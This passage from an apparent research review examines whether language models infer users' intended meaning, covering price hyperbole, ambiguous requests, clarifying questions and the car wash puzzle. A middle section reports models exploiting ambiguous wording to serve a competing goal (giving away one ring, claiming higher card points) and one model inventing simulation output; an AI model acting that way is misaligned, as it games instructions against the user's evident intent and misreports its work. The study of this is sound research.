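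Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured the likelihoods that models assign to what a speaker might say. In one prompt, Bob paid $100 for a laptop, thinks that was too much and wants to convey both the price and his opinion of it. The model rated how likely he was to say that it cost $1,000. Combined with the models' priors, these likelihoods gave results that correlated with human interpretations at 0.76 to 0.80. This is lower than the correlation for priors alone, which suggests that the models estimate what people say less accurately than what things cost. But it is well above the correlation for the models' direct answers, so the likelihoods they assign to non-literal speech don't seem to explain why they took the prices so literally.

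The models also reversed the human pattern for round and sharp numbers. People tend to read "$50" as roughly $50 and "$48" as exactly $48. RSA explains this by the speaker's effort, since someone who bothers to say an exact number probably means it. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probability of the exact price with that of prices within three dollars of it. People slightly preferred exact readings of sharp numbers like $48, whereas the models strongly preferred exact readings of round ones. A listener who expected most prices to be round and ignored the speaker's effort would make this mistake, though other explanations are possible.

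The researchers then tried to teach the models the inference with one worked example, in which Anne tells a friend that her toaster cost $1,000. The full version explains what Anne might want to convey and that toasters rarely cost that much, then concludes that she is exaggerating. One shorter version covers only her possible goals, and another covers only the usual price of toasters. The table shows how closely the models' interpretations then correlated with people's.

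| Worked example | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Goals and prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Reminding the models about prices helped more than walking them through the whole inference, which fits the idea that they had a good prior but didn't use it until prompted. However, the examples also differ in the question they cover. The full example is about whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive, while the shorter ones are about how likely it is to have cost $50, which is the type of question the models then had to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the goals-only example had the same advantage and helped much less. But the prices-only example also nearly states the answer, since it says that an unlikely price probably isn't the true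 one.

### The same test on newer models

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the price task as part of a much larger project. They converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured agreement with people by R², the squared correlation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.59 on the text experiments, compared with an estimated 0.93 based on the consistency of human answers. Those experiments also cover moral judgement, causal reasoning and other subjects, so the average is only weak evidence about interpretation in particular.

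Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an R² of 0.39 on the price task. Thirty new human participants scored 0.79 against the original participants, so noise in the human data explains only part of the model's shortfall. The model's score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the earlier study. If the two scoring methods are comparable, newer models have become much better at the task without a worked example but still don't interpret prices as people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.95 and 0.93 on two other language experiments, one of them about politeness, so the weakness isn't general to pragmatics.

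In one item that Wu and colleagues describe in detail, Fred has bought a laptop, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and he replies, "It cost $51." People gave the literal price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a probability of 100% in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90 to 95% in half of its runs and rated every price equally in the other half.

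The researchers chose this item because the disagreement was severe, so it isn't typical. It's also a poor example of model error, since a second-hand laptop could well cost $51 and people may have given varied answers because the remark puzzled them. A literal reading of the $10,000 kettle is much harder to defend.

### Whether stated probabilities are a fair guide

One objection to all of these results is that the probabilities a model states may have little to do with how it behaves. An assistant that rates a $10,000 price for a kettle as nearly impossible might still enter $10,000 when asked to record Daniel's expenses. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to users' opinions, sets this objection aside by treating a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states, without assuming that they match anything inside the network. On that definition, the kettle study shows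 that a model's answers to different questions are inconsistent, which is a more limited finding than that the model fails to reason.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly, using medical diagnosis. They gave models 200 cases from each of four tasks and asked, in separate chats, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or abstain. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the one who turns out to have it. If it does this regularly, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

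This happened to some extent in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. The researchers also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and found a clear failure only for Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever.

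A strong model's stated probabilities are a useful but incomplete guide to its decisions, at least in medicine. The kettle study used older models and a different kind of question. Its price priors are unlikely to be arbitrary, since they closely matched people's. This match shows that the models contain information about kettle prices, but not that they use it when someone mentions a price.

Models may also contradict themselves from one chat to the next. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching various review scores. A model that considers a score of at least 95% more likely than a score of at least 90% breaks the rules of probability, and a bookmaker could use its answers to guarantee a profit. When the researchers asked each question in a new chat, such contradictions appeared in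 more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Tsvilodub and colleagues elicited priors and interpretations with separate prompts, so part of the mismatch they found may be this kind of inconsistency. They averaged ten answers to each question, which reduces random variation but not a consistent difference between two ways of asking. Putting all the questions in one chat would create a different problem, because the model could make its later answers agree with its earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly predicted Mary's behaviour better after being reminded in the prompt of what she knew, but a user who types "give me the short version" provides no such reminder.

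A model's repeated answers can also vary far less than people's do. In the CogGym experiments, Claude Opus 4.7's answers varied about 10% as much as people's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's varied 38% as much. When Wu and colleagues instead asked Gemini to predict how a group of people would respond, the spread it predicted was usually much closer to the real one. A model may therefore be able to describe a range of readings that it almost never adopts. A researcher who estimated the model's posterior by counting its choices would get a different result from one who asked it to describe the distribution.

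### How far models shift on new evidence

Another way to test the inference is to compare a model's probabilities before and after it receives a piece of evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, taking the probabilities from the models' next-word predictions instead of asking the models for numbers. In one of their texts, someone's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that this person prefers reading social observers.

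For two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' rule gives the expected update, which the researchers compared with the model's observed one:

expected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation. All the probabilities come from the model itself, so a model can score well even if it is wrong about who reads Jane Austen.

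The correlation was above zero for every model and mostly higher for larger ones. It reached 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, which has about 15 billion parameters. A positive correlation shows that stronger evidence produces larger updates, but it doesn't measure whether they are large enough, and every model's updates were too small. The slope of observed against expected updates would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and it was 0.48 for that Qwen model.

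An update that small could change a default reading. In the earlier example, wording ten times as likely under a summary as under a trim raised the probability of a summary from 0.2 to 0.71. A listener with a slope of 0.48 would update as if the wording were only about three times as likely (10^0.48 ≈ 3), which would raise the probability to just 0.43, so it would trim the draft. The user would get the wrong document even though the listener's prior and likelihoods were both right.

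These were all base models with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the figure doesn't apply to a current assistant. Imran and colleagues also found that updates were smallest when the model assigned the text of the evidence a low probability, so some of the shortfall may come from how they measured belief.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next one. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. As the flips accumulated, the predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that recent flips counted for more than older ones. They attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than poor updating, which is nearly the opposite of the kettle study's diagnosis.

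The two studies can both be right, because they gave the models very different kinds of evidence. A run of coin flips is a pattern, and training on text prediction teaches a model to continue patterns. Daniel's remark is a single piece of evidence, and its meaning depends on why he made it. How the researchers obtained the priors may also matter. Gupta and colleagues took theirs from the models' word predictions, and a model that tends to write "heads" might still give the chance of heads as 50% when asked.

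Their results are also relevant to how a developer might correct a prior. When the prompt stated that a coin landed on heads some percentage of the time, base models continued to favour heads, largely regardless of the percentage. The statement affected instruction-tuned models more, but they did well mainly when the coin always landed the same way. A few example flips worked better than the description. If requests behave similarly, showing a model several users who wanted trims could shift its prior more than stating that most users want them, though coin flips in small models are weak evidence for this.

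### What explicit reasoning repairs

More capable models can carry out Bayesian updating almost perfectly when they can work through the steps. Filbry and colleagues tested this with two games. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers compared its final probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgements of how well each answer fits each animal. In ProteinWorld, the model classifies an invented protein from the results of invented experiments. The prompt supplies the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, so the correct posterior can be calculated exactly.

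Models that had to answer without reasoning did badly at both. Their probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones, and by the end each gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did. With reasoning on, newer models calculated the simple ProteinWorld posteriors almost exactly. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with itself through ten questions about animals.

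In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the calculation has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but, without a way to run one, made up the output. Once it could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and produced posteriors that were close to correct.

Reasoning therefore removes most of the errors in combining a prior with evidence when the prompt presents the task as a calculation. A request for "the short version" doesn't indicate that a calculation is necessary or which intents to compare. The Twenty Questions result is more relevant because the model had to supply its own likelihoods. But every animal had the same prior, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would use the right prior unprompted, which was the apparent failure with the kettle.

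### Comparing models with RSA speakers and listeners

Researchers can also compare models directly with RSA, as either speakers or listeners. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct as a speaker in 2,940 reference games, each with seven pieces of furniture. In a room with one red chair, a speaker trying to be brief and clear might say "the red chair" and leave out its size and the direction it faces. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible description and compared these probabilities with those of an RSA speaker.

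The model and RSA agreed moderately on the order of the descriptions but only weakly on their probabilities, with a correlation of about 0.3. The model favoured full literal descriptions and gave little probability to many of the short, informative ones that RSA ranked highly. Varying the RSA speaker's rationality, α, from 0.2 to 3 made little difference, so the mismatch didn't arise simply because the assumed speaker was too careful or too careless.

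This result comes from one small model. A model that doesn't talk as people do can still interpret their requests well, because interpretation requires knowing what people would say.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes a test of models as speakers and listeners, based on a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the listener guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person's clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. When the best models in each family played the listener, their guesses correlated with people's average guesses at above 0.9. Adding an explicit RSA calculation barely improved their accuracy.

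This result is far better than the one from the same kind of test with prices, probably because the game involves almost no prior. The target can be anywhere on the scale, so a listener only has to know roughly how cold early winter is. The kettle example is difficult because the prior conflicts with the literal meaning. A model that relied on the words alone would do well at the game and badly on the kettle example.

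The models' guesses were also much more concentrated than people's. The researchers suspect this is why RSA didn't help the listeners, since reweighting possible answers changes little when one already has nearly all of the probability. Another possibility is that the models were already making the inference. When they reasoned in writing, they often considered what else the speaker could have said.

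RSA did help when the models were speakers. The table shows the average distance between human listeners' guesses and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people.

| Source of the clue | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 15.5 |
| Model, reasoning step by step | 14.2 |
| Model, answering directly, with RSA | 11.9 |
| Model, reasoning step by step, with RSA | 11.6 |
| People | 9.0 |

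In the RSA versions, the model proposed 32 clues, estimated how a listener would interpret each one and favoured those likely to lead to the right number. The model could judge a clue's effect on a listener, but it didn't make full use of that ability when it produced a clue directly. The kettle study found much the same when the model was the listener. In both studies, a program that combined the model's own judgements did better than the model alone.

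### How rational models expect people to be

Researchers who use RSA usually choose α to fit their data, so a good fit doesn't reveal how rational a model takes speakers to be. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from outside language in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles, and compared the answers with a large collection of human choices. The models' answers followed the gambles' expected values more closely than the human choices did.

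The researchers also asked models to do the reverse, inferring what someone wants from what they choose, and the models' conclusions were very similar to people's. Like the models, people overestimate how rational others are when they interpret their behaviour. The models seem to have learned how people explain each other's choices better than how people make choices.

If the same is true of words, a model will act like a listener with a high α and read too much into the user's exact phrase. It wouldn't allow for people who choose their words loosely, so it would too often return a summary when someone asks for "the short version". Human readers make the same mistake, so human raters might not notice it. However, choosing a gamble and choosing a phrase are different tasks, and the models' literal reading of prices suggests that they don't always infer the speaker's reasons.

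### An assistant built to make the inference

Engineers can write the reasoning of a Bayesian listener into a program instead of testing whether a model already reasons that way. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIPS, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS helps a person in a simulated world, such as a grid of locked doors, keys and gems similar to the one in the earlier test of incomplete instructions. It assumes that the person has a goal, plans sensibly towards it, and expects the assistant to cooperate.

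For each possible goal, CLIPS works out what plan the person might have. It checks how well that plan explains what they have done so far, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to give the instruction. It combines these into a posterior over goals using Bayes' rule. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible, rather than acting only on the most probable one, so it can help before it is sure what the person wants.

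In tests on the gem puzzles and on household tasks, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It also outperformed a program that followed instructions literally, and its conclusions were close to those of human raters. The language model inside CLIPS only judges how well an instruction fits a plan, and the rest of the system handles everything else. This design is consistent with the evidence from the kettle and the party game, where models' separate judgements were better than their unaided answers.

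The prior in CLIPS is also a set of numbers that a developer can read and change, whereas researchers have to estimate a chat model's prior. But someone first has to specify the possible goals and how actions lead to them. That is feasible when the goals are four gems behind locked doors, but no one has a complete list of what a person might want when they paste in a draft and ask for "the short version". A program like CLIPS could not consider an intent that its designers had left out.

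## What models do with ambiguous requests

CLIPS evaluates each action it could take against everything the person might want. A chat model given an ambiguous request faces a similar choice, which includes asking the user what they meant. Whether it asks or answers is indirect evidence of its de facto prior over intent.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a wrong answer costs the user 1, a question costs them c, and their reply to the question would settle the matter. If the likeliest reading has probability p, answering straight away has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. Asking costs c whatever the user meant. So the model should ask when

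1 − p > c

Let p be the probability that the model's guess about the user's intent is right, and let c be how much a question bothers the user relative to a wrong answer. If c = 0.1, the model should ask at p = 0.8, where guessing bothers the user twice as much on average as asking, and answer at p = 0.95, where guessing bothers the user half as much. For "the short version", where the posterior for a summary was 0.71, the model should ask if a question would bother the user less than 29% as much as getting the wrong document.

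The right value of c depends on the task. An unwanted summary does little harm, so a question might be half as annoying as the mistake. If an agent is about to delete files, the annoyance of a question is tiny compared with the harm of deleting the wrong ones. If a question reveals what the user wants only with probability s, and the model otherwise has to guess as before, it should ask when s(1 − p) > c. In the example with p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the question has to succeed more than half the time.

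*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a system deciding when to ask for clarification back to work around 2000 by Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek, who used expected utility to make that decision in speech systems.

### Why a direct answer doesn't reveal the prior

If a model follows this rule and answers directly, an observer learns only that 1 − p was no greater than c. The table shows three imaginary models that all respond to "the short version" with a summary and don't ask a question. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone who wants a summary would use this wording, divided by the probability that someone who wants a trim would use it.

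| Why it answers directly | Prior for a summary | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Assumed cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prior | 0.95 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Sharp likelihood | 0.5 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| High assumed cost of asking | 0.2 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.3 |

The models' priors range from 0.2 to 0.95, but their behaviour is identical. A model that had learned never to ask for clarification would also behave this way.

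A researcher could tell the three models apart with a request whose wording is equally likely under both intents, a summary or a trimmed version, so that each model falls back on its prior. The model with the confident prior would still return a summary. The model with the sharp likelihood would be evenly split between the two intents and would ask which one the user meant. The model with a high penalty for asking questions would return a trimmed version, because its prior for that intent is 0.8. Few studies of ambiguity include a control like this.

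*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting a model's different answers over many attempts can be a misleading test of whether a question is ambiguous. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, but if the same building is tallest by both measures, the answers will not differ. A model that knows the answer under only one reading may also repeat it under the others. Conversely, a model may give different answers to two phrasings of a single reading, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

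Nahum and colleagues instead have a model list the possible readings, merge the duplicates and, in one version, estimate how likely each is. Most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, for example, probably mean the American bill and not the Canadian or Australian one. On three sets of questions, this method did slightly better than methods based on answers, ranking an ambiguous question above a clear one about 63% of the time compared with 61%, but neither result is far above the 50% expected by chance. The estimates are also stated probabilities, which a model may not use when it responds, as the price experiments showed.

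### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, the models answered nearly all of them directly, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5%.

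The recognition figure overstates how well the models detect ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called everything ambiguous would have scored 100%. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a model that notices a second reading can still be right to answer if that reading is unlikely or the user can easily ask again.

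Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. The models then answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often, even though a passage about *Annie* doesn't show which version the user had in mind. They seem to have treated having an answer available as a reason to think the user's question was clear.

All ten models are old; the newest are from the GPT-4.1 family. Later models still rarely ask clarifying questions, but the rate varies more between them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the agents' questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the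 user had already specified.

The same agents asked far more often when the user invited questions. On tasks that involve taking an action, they asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review things first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead. Some of this difference is just obedience. But the instructions also changed how welcome a question was, which suggests that much of the agents' failure to ask elsewhere comes from an assumption that questions are unwelcome.

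In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators reviewed 100 requests from which researchers had removed details and judged that at least 96% called for a clarifying question. By default, Qwen3.5-27B asked one about 2% of the time. The annotators could also see the complete requests, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the vague versions might have asked less often, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

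*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that on programming tasks with ambiguous requirements, nearly every model asked fewer questions than the task needed. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with its thinking mode on. Models do ask when enough information is missing. When *AM-Bench* (2026) removed details from a task about filtering bank transactions, GPT-Sol asked which company to look for and where to write the output.

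Training can also change the habit a great deal. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases when clear instructions were included. Nothing about that training requires the agent to have changed its view of what users want. An asking rate is partly a policy, which developers can adjust separately from any prior. (Su and Cardie suspect that ordinary tuning rewards answers over questions, which comparisons of models before and after tuning can test.)

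*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) divides direct answers into those that state an assumption and those that show no sign of noticing a gap in the request. When a model asked for a summary adds "I've assumed you want one paragraph," the user can see which reading it chose and easily correct it. The statement also shows researchers that the model represented the choice in some form, which a summary alone doesn't.

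### When guessing serves the user better

Asking more questions isn't always better. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models converse with a simulated user who had one particular reading of an ambiguous request in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions and otherwise told the model to use its judgement. A conversation counted as clean if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.4's conversations that were clean under different instructions.

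| Instruction | Factual questions | Database queries | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 24.6 | 17.4 | 29.6 |
| Guidelines drawn from earlier mistakes | 39.5 | 44.8 | 32.0 |

Without instructions, GPT-5.4 mostly guessed. Telling it to ask gave worse results on factual questions and database queries, but better results on charts, where requests tended to leave more choices open. On the factual questions, the instruction cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and made conversations more than twice as long. After getting an answer, the model would ask about finer and finer versions of the same point. In terms of the decision rule, its questions counted for more than one c and often settled nothing.

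The guidelines did best on all three tasks. To write them, the researchers had an AI coding tool review 600 conversations and note recurring mistakes of both kinds.

These figures probably make guessing look worse than it is. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 ambiguous factual questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each possible meaning, so the simulated users wanted obscure readings as often as obvious ones. A model that always chose the same reading of a given question could be right in at most 31% of cases, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about that. Real users don't intend each meaning equally often. If nine in ten people who ask about the ten-dollar bill mean the American one, a model that assumes so will usually be right, but on this test it would score no higher than a model that always assumed a rarer meaning.

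The models' wrong assumptions are some evidence of their de facto priors. The models tended to choose the American version over the British one and the film over the radio programme, which Dutta and colleagues call the "default entity trap". Whether those defaults are bad depends on who is asking. The models also sometimes ignored a detail such as "episode 11" and answered about the first or latest episode. A prior over what users want can't justify that error, because the user had specified the episode.

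### Offering several readings

A model can also answer more than one reading at once. If looking through the answers adds a loss of r for the user, and the readings covered have a combined probability of q, the expected loss is r + (1 − q). For "the short version", returning both a trimmed draft and a one-paragraph summary covers both readings in the two-intent example, so it beats guessing whenever r is below 0.29 and beats asking whenever r is below c. This works well for short documents but not for sending an email or making a payment.

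Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to state each reading of an ambiguous request and answer each one. Given a database request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for not adding spurious alternatives when it was clear.

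The trained model found every valid answer for 74% of the ambiguous database requests. With instructions alone, the same model did so for 4%, and a version with 235 billion parameters did so for 18%. On a different set of database questions, which it hadn't trained on, the trained model found every answer for 49%. When it was asked clear questions about a passage of text, only 41% of the answers it offered were correct, mainly because it added unnecessary alternatives. Saparina and Lapata consider offering too many readings preferable to silently choosing the wrong one, at least where safety matters, though users who ask clear questions might disagree.

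They also found that sampling many responses from a model doesn't recover the readings that a request allows. This may explain why Dutta and colleagues saw little difference in how many conversations were clean when they had GPT-5.4 ask a question only if eight sampled interpretations varied enough. If the samples are all similar, a rule based on their spread will rarely trigger a question, even when users' intents differ widely.

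### Readings that suit another goal

So far a direct answer has counted as the model's best guess about what the user wants, however the model weighed the consequences. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) show that a model can answer directly without giving its best guess. They told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, such as some gold rings. Giving one ring arguably complies, but hardly anyone who asks for some rings wants only one.

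Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same, even when 10,000 were available. Both models chose "more than one" every time when asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave away more than one.

A second experiment used a card game with ambiguous scoring rules. Under one rule, a card earns 10 points if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H, which earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself and 90 if the card must be a diamond either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and claimed 90 points. Each problem also had a version with the points swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude gained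 the most of any model, but it was far from choosing the higher-scoring reading every time.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar but less informative test with tax rules. When asked what the government would prefer, several models answered that it would like people to pay *less* tax, and some cited the economic benefits. A model that picks the lower rate on that assumption isn't exploiting anything.

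The rings and card game cases show why it is hard to infer priors from behaviour. Llama apparently chose the reading that best served its other instruction, as long as the wording allowed it, rather than the most probable reading. A researcher who treated these choices as best guesses would conclude that Llama's prior is that people who ask for "some" usually want one, but it gave the opposite answer when asked. Better information about users wouldn't change its behaviour, because its answer was already right.

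The instruction to hoard objects was explicit, and these models are old, so the experiments don't show that assistants do this in everyday use. But businesses that build on a model give it their own goals, such as keeping replies short. If a customer-service model treats a vague complaint as a request for information rather than a refund, the company's instructions could be the reason. A researcher can check this by repeating the request without the competing instruction.

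### The car wash question

A model can also miss the purpose of a request. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test from that period by the software company Opper, 42 models recommended walking. The 11 that answered correctly on the first try included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

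The models have the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts at the bare question but got 85% right when it had to set out the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 100% right with the same instructions, but at most 30% when they were part of a long prompt of the kind used in commercial products.

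Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might correctly answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it tends to choose driving in general. To tell the two apart, they wrote pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. For example, moving a couch may require a vehicle, while moving a lamp may not. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models and people chose the action that the hidden requirement calls for.

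| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the left-hand column, but the right-hand column shows that some of its success came from favoring the cautious option. Requirements like the car wash's, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. In a broader set of less carefully paired questions, GPT-5.4 got only 61% of the questions with this kind of requirement right.

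Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking, compared with a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The need for the car lowered each model's preference for walking, in log-odds, by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Under Bayes' rule, ordinary evidence shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount in this way, but the need for the car should rule out walking altogether. Six of the seven models still favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but it understood the goal no better than the others. It barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest reduction in that preference was enough to change its answer.

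Newer models do badly on harder puzzles of the same type. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers selected items that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate everyday performance. In 22% of cases, GPT-5.5 identified the problem but went along with the request anyway, much as the models in Su and Cardie's study identified ambiguous questions but still answered them.

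### What conversation logs add

Test questions can't show how often ambiguity causes trouble in practice, or what real users meant. Shaikh and colleagues studied this in logs of conversations with Bing Chat and, from the public WildChat collection, with OpenAI models. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users clarified things for them in 6% of theirs. The study treats the 2% as far too low, but in the conversations it examined where a person played the assistant, that person asked at the same rate. Users had to correct or restate their requests in roughly 23% of their messages to AI assistants, compared with 7% of their messages to human ones. The human conversations were about more limited tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the people playing assistants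 apparently misunderstood users less often without asking for clarification more often.

Users also sometimes had to correct or restate a request more than once. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with a message that corrected or restated an earlier request. After one such message, the user's next message was also a correction or restatement 30% of the time. Among people who used the service more than once, about 11% of sessions were new attempts at a task they had tried within the previous half hour.

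Assistants may have dealt with uncertainty most often by writing more. Shaikh and colleagues judged that 45% of assistant messages went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of messages from people playing the assistant. Someone who asks for a story might get both a plan for writing one and an example story. Some of this extra text is padding, but some of it covers several possible intents, as Saparina and Lapata's lists do, though without labels. A reader can't tell from a response with both a plan and a story which intent the model treated as more likely.

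The researchers then built a test from WildChat requests, using a model trained to predict from a user's opening message, such as "I need to remove a heart", whether the user would later need to clarify or follow up. Models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 generations responded suitably to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked a question in only about 2% of those that needed one. The prediction model was only modestly accurate, although the researchers kept only the requests for which its prediction was correct.

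For research on priors, the most useful part of conversation logs is users' corrections. When a user writes that they meant JavaScript and not Python, the message shows both the model's default reading and what the user intended. Enough corrections would show where a model's assumptions differ from what its users want, with each intent weighted by how often it occurs. The sample would still be biased, because a user who fixes a wrong document by hand leaves no correction in the log.

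## Theory of how training sets a prior over intent

The default interpretations that users correct come largely from training. Theorists have worked out what text prediction and preference tuning do under ideal conditions. Their results describe the probability a model assigns to each response, and applying them to a prior over intent requires further assumptions.

### What predicting text rewards

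A base model learns by predicting the next word. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimising this penalty brings the model's distribution over text as close as possible to that of its training data.

Suppose "give me the short version" appears in many documents, followed by a summary in 60% of them and a trimmed text in 40%. If we treat each continuation as a single choice, a model that predicts the 60–40 split has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives the summary 90% has an average penalty of 0.98, and one that gives it 100% incurs an infinite penalty the first time a trimmed text appears. The model therefore does best by reproducing the split among writers, even if every writer knew exactly what they meant.

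For a prompt x and a continuation y, the ideal prediction is an average over the possible intents m:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, m) P(m | x)

By Bayes' rule, P(m | x) depends on a prior, P(m), which here is the frequency of each intent among the people who wrote such text.

### Inferring a concept from a prompt

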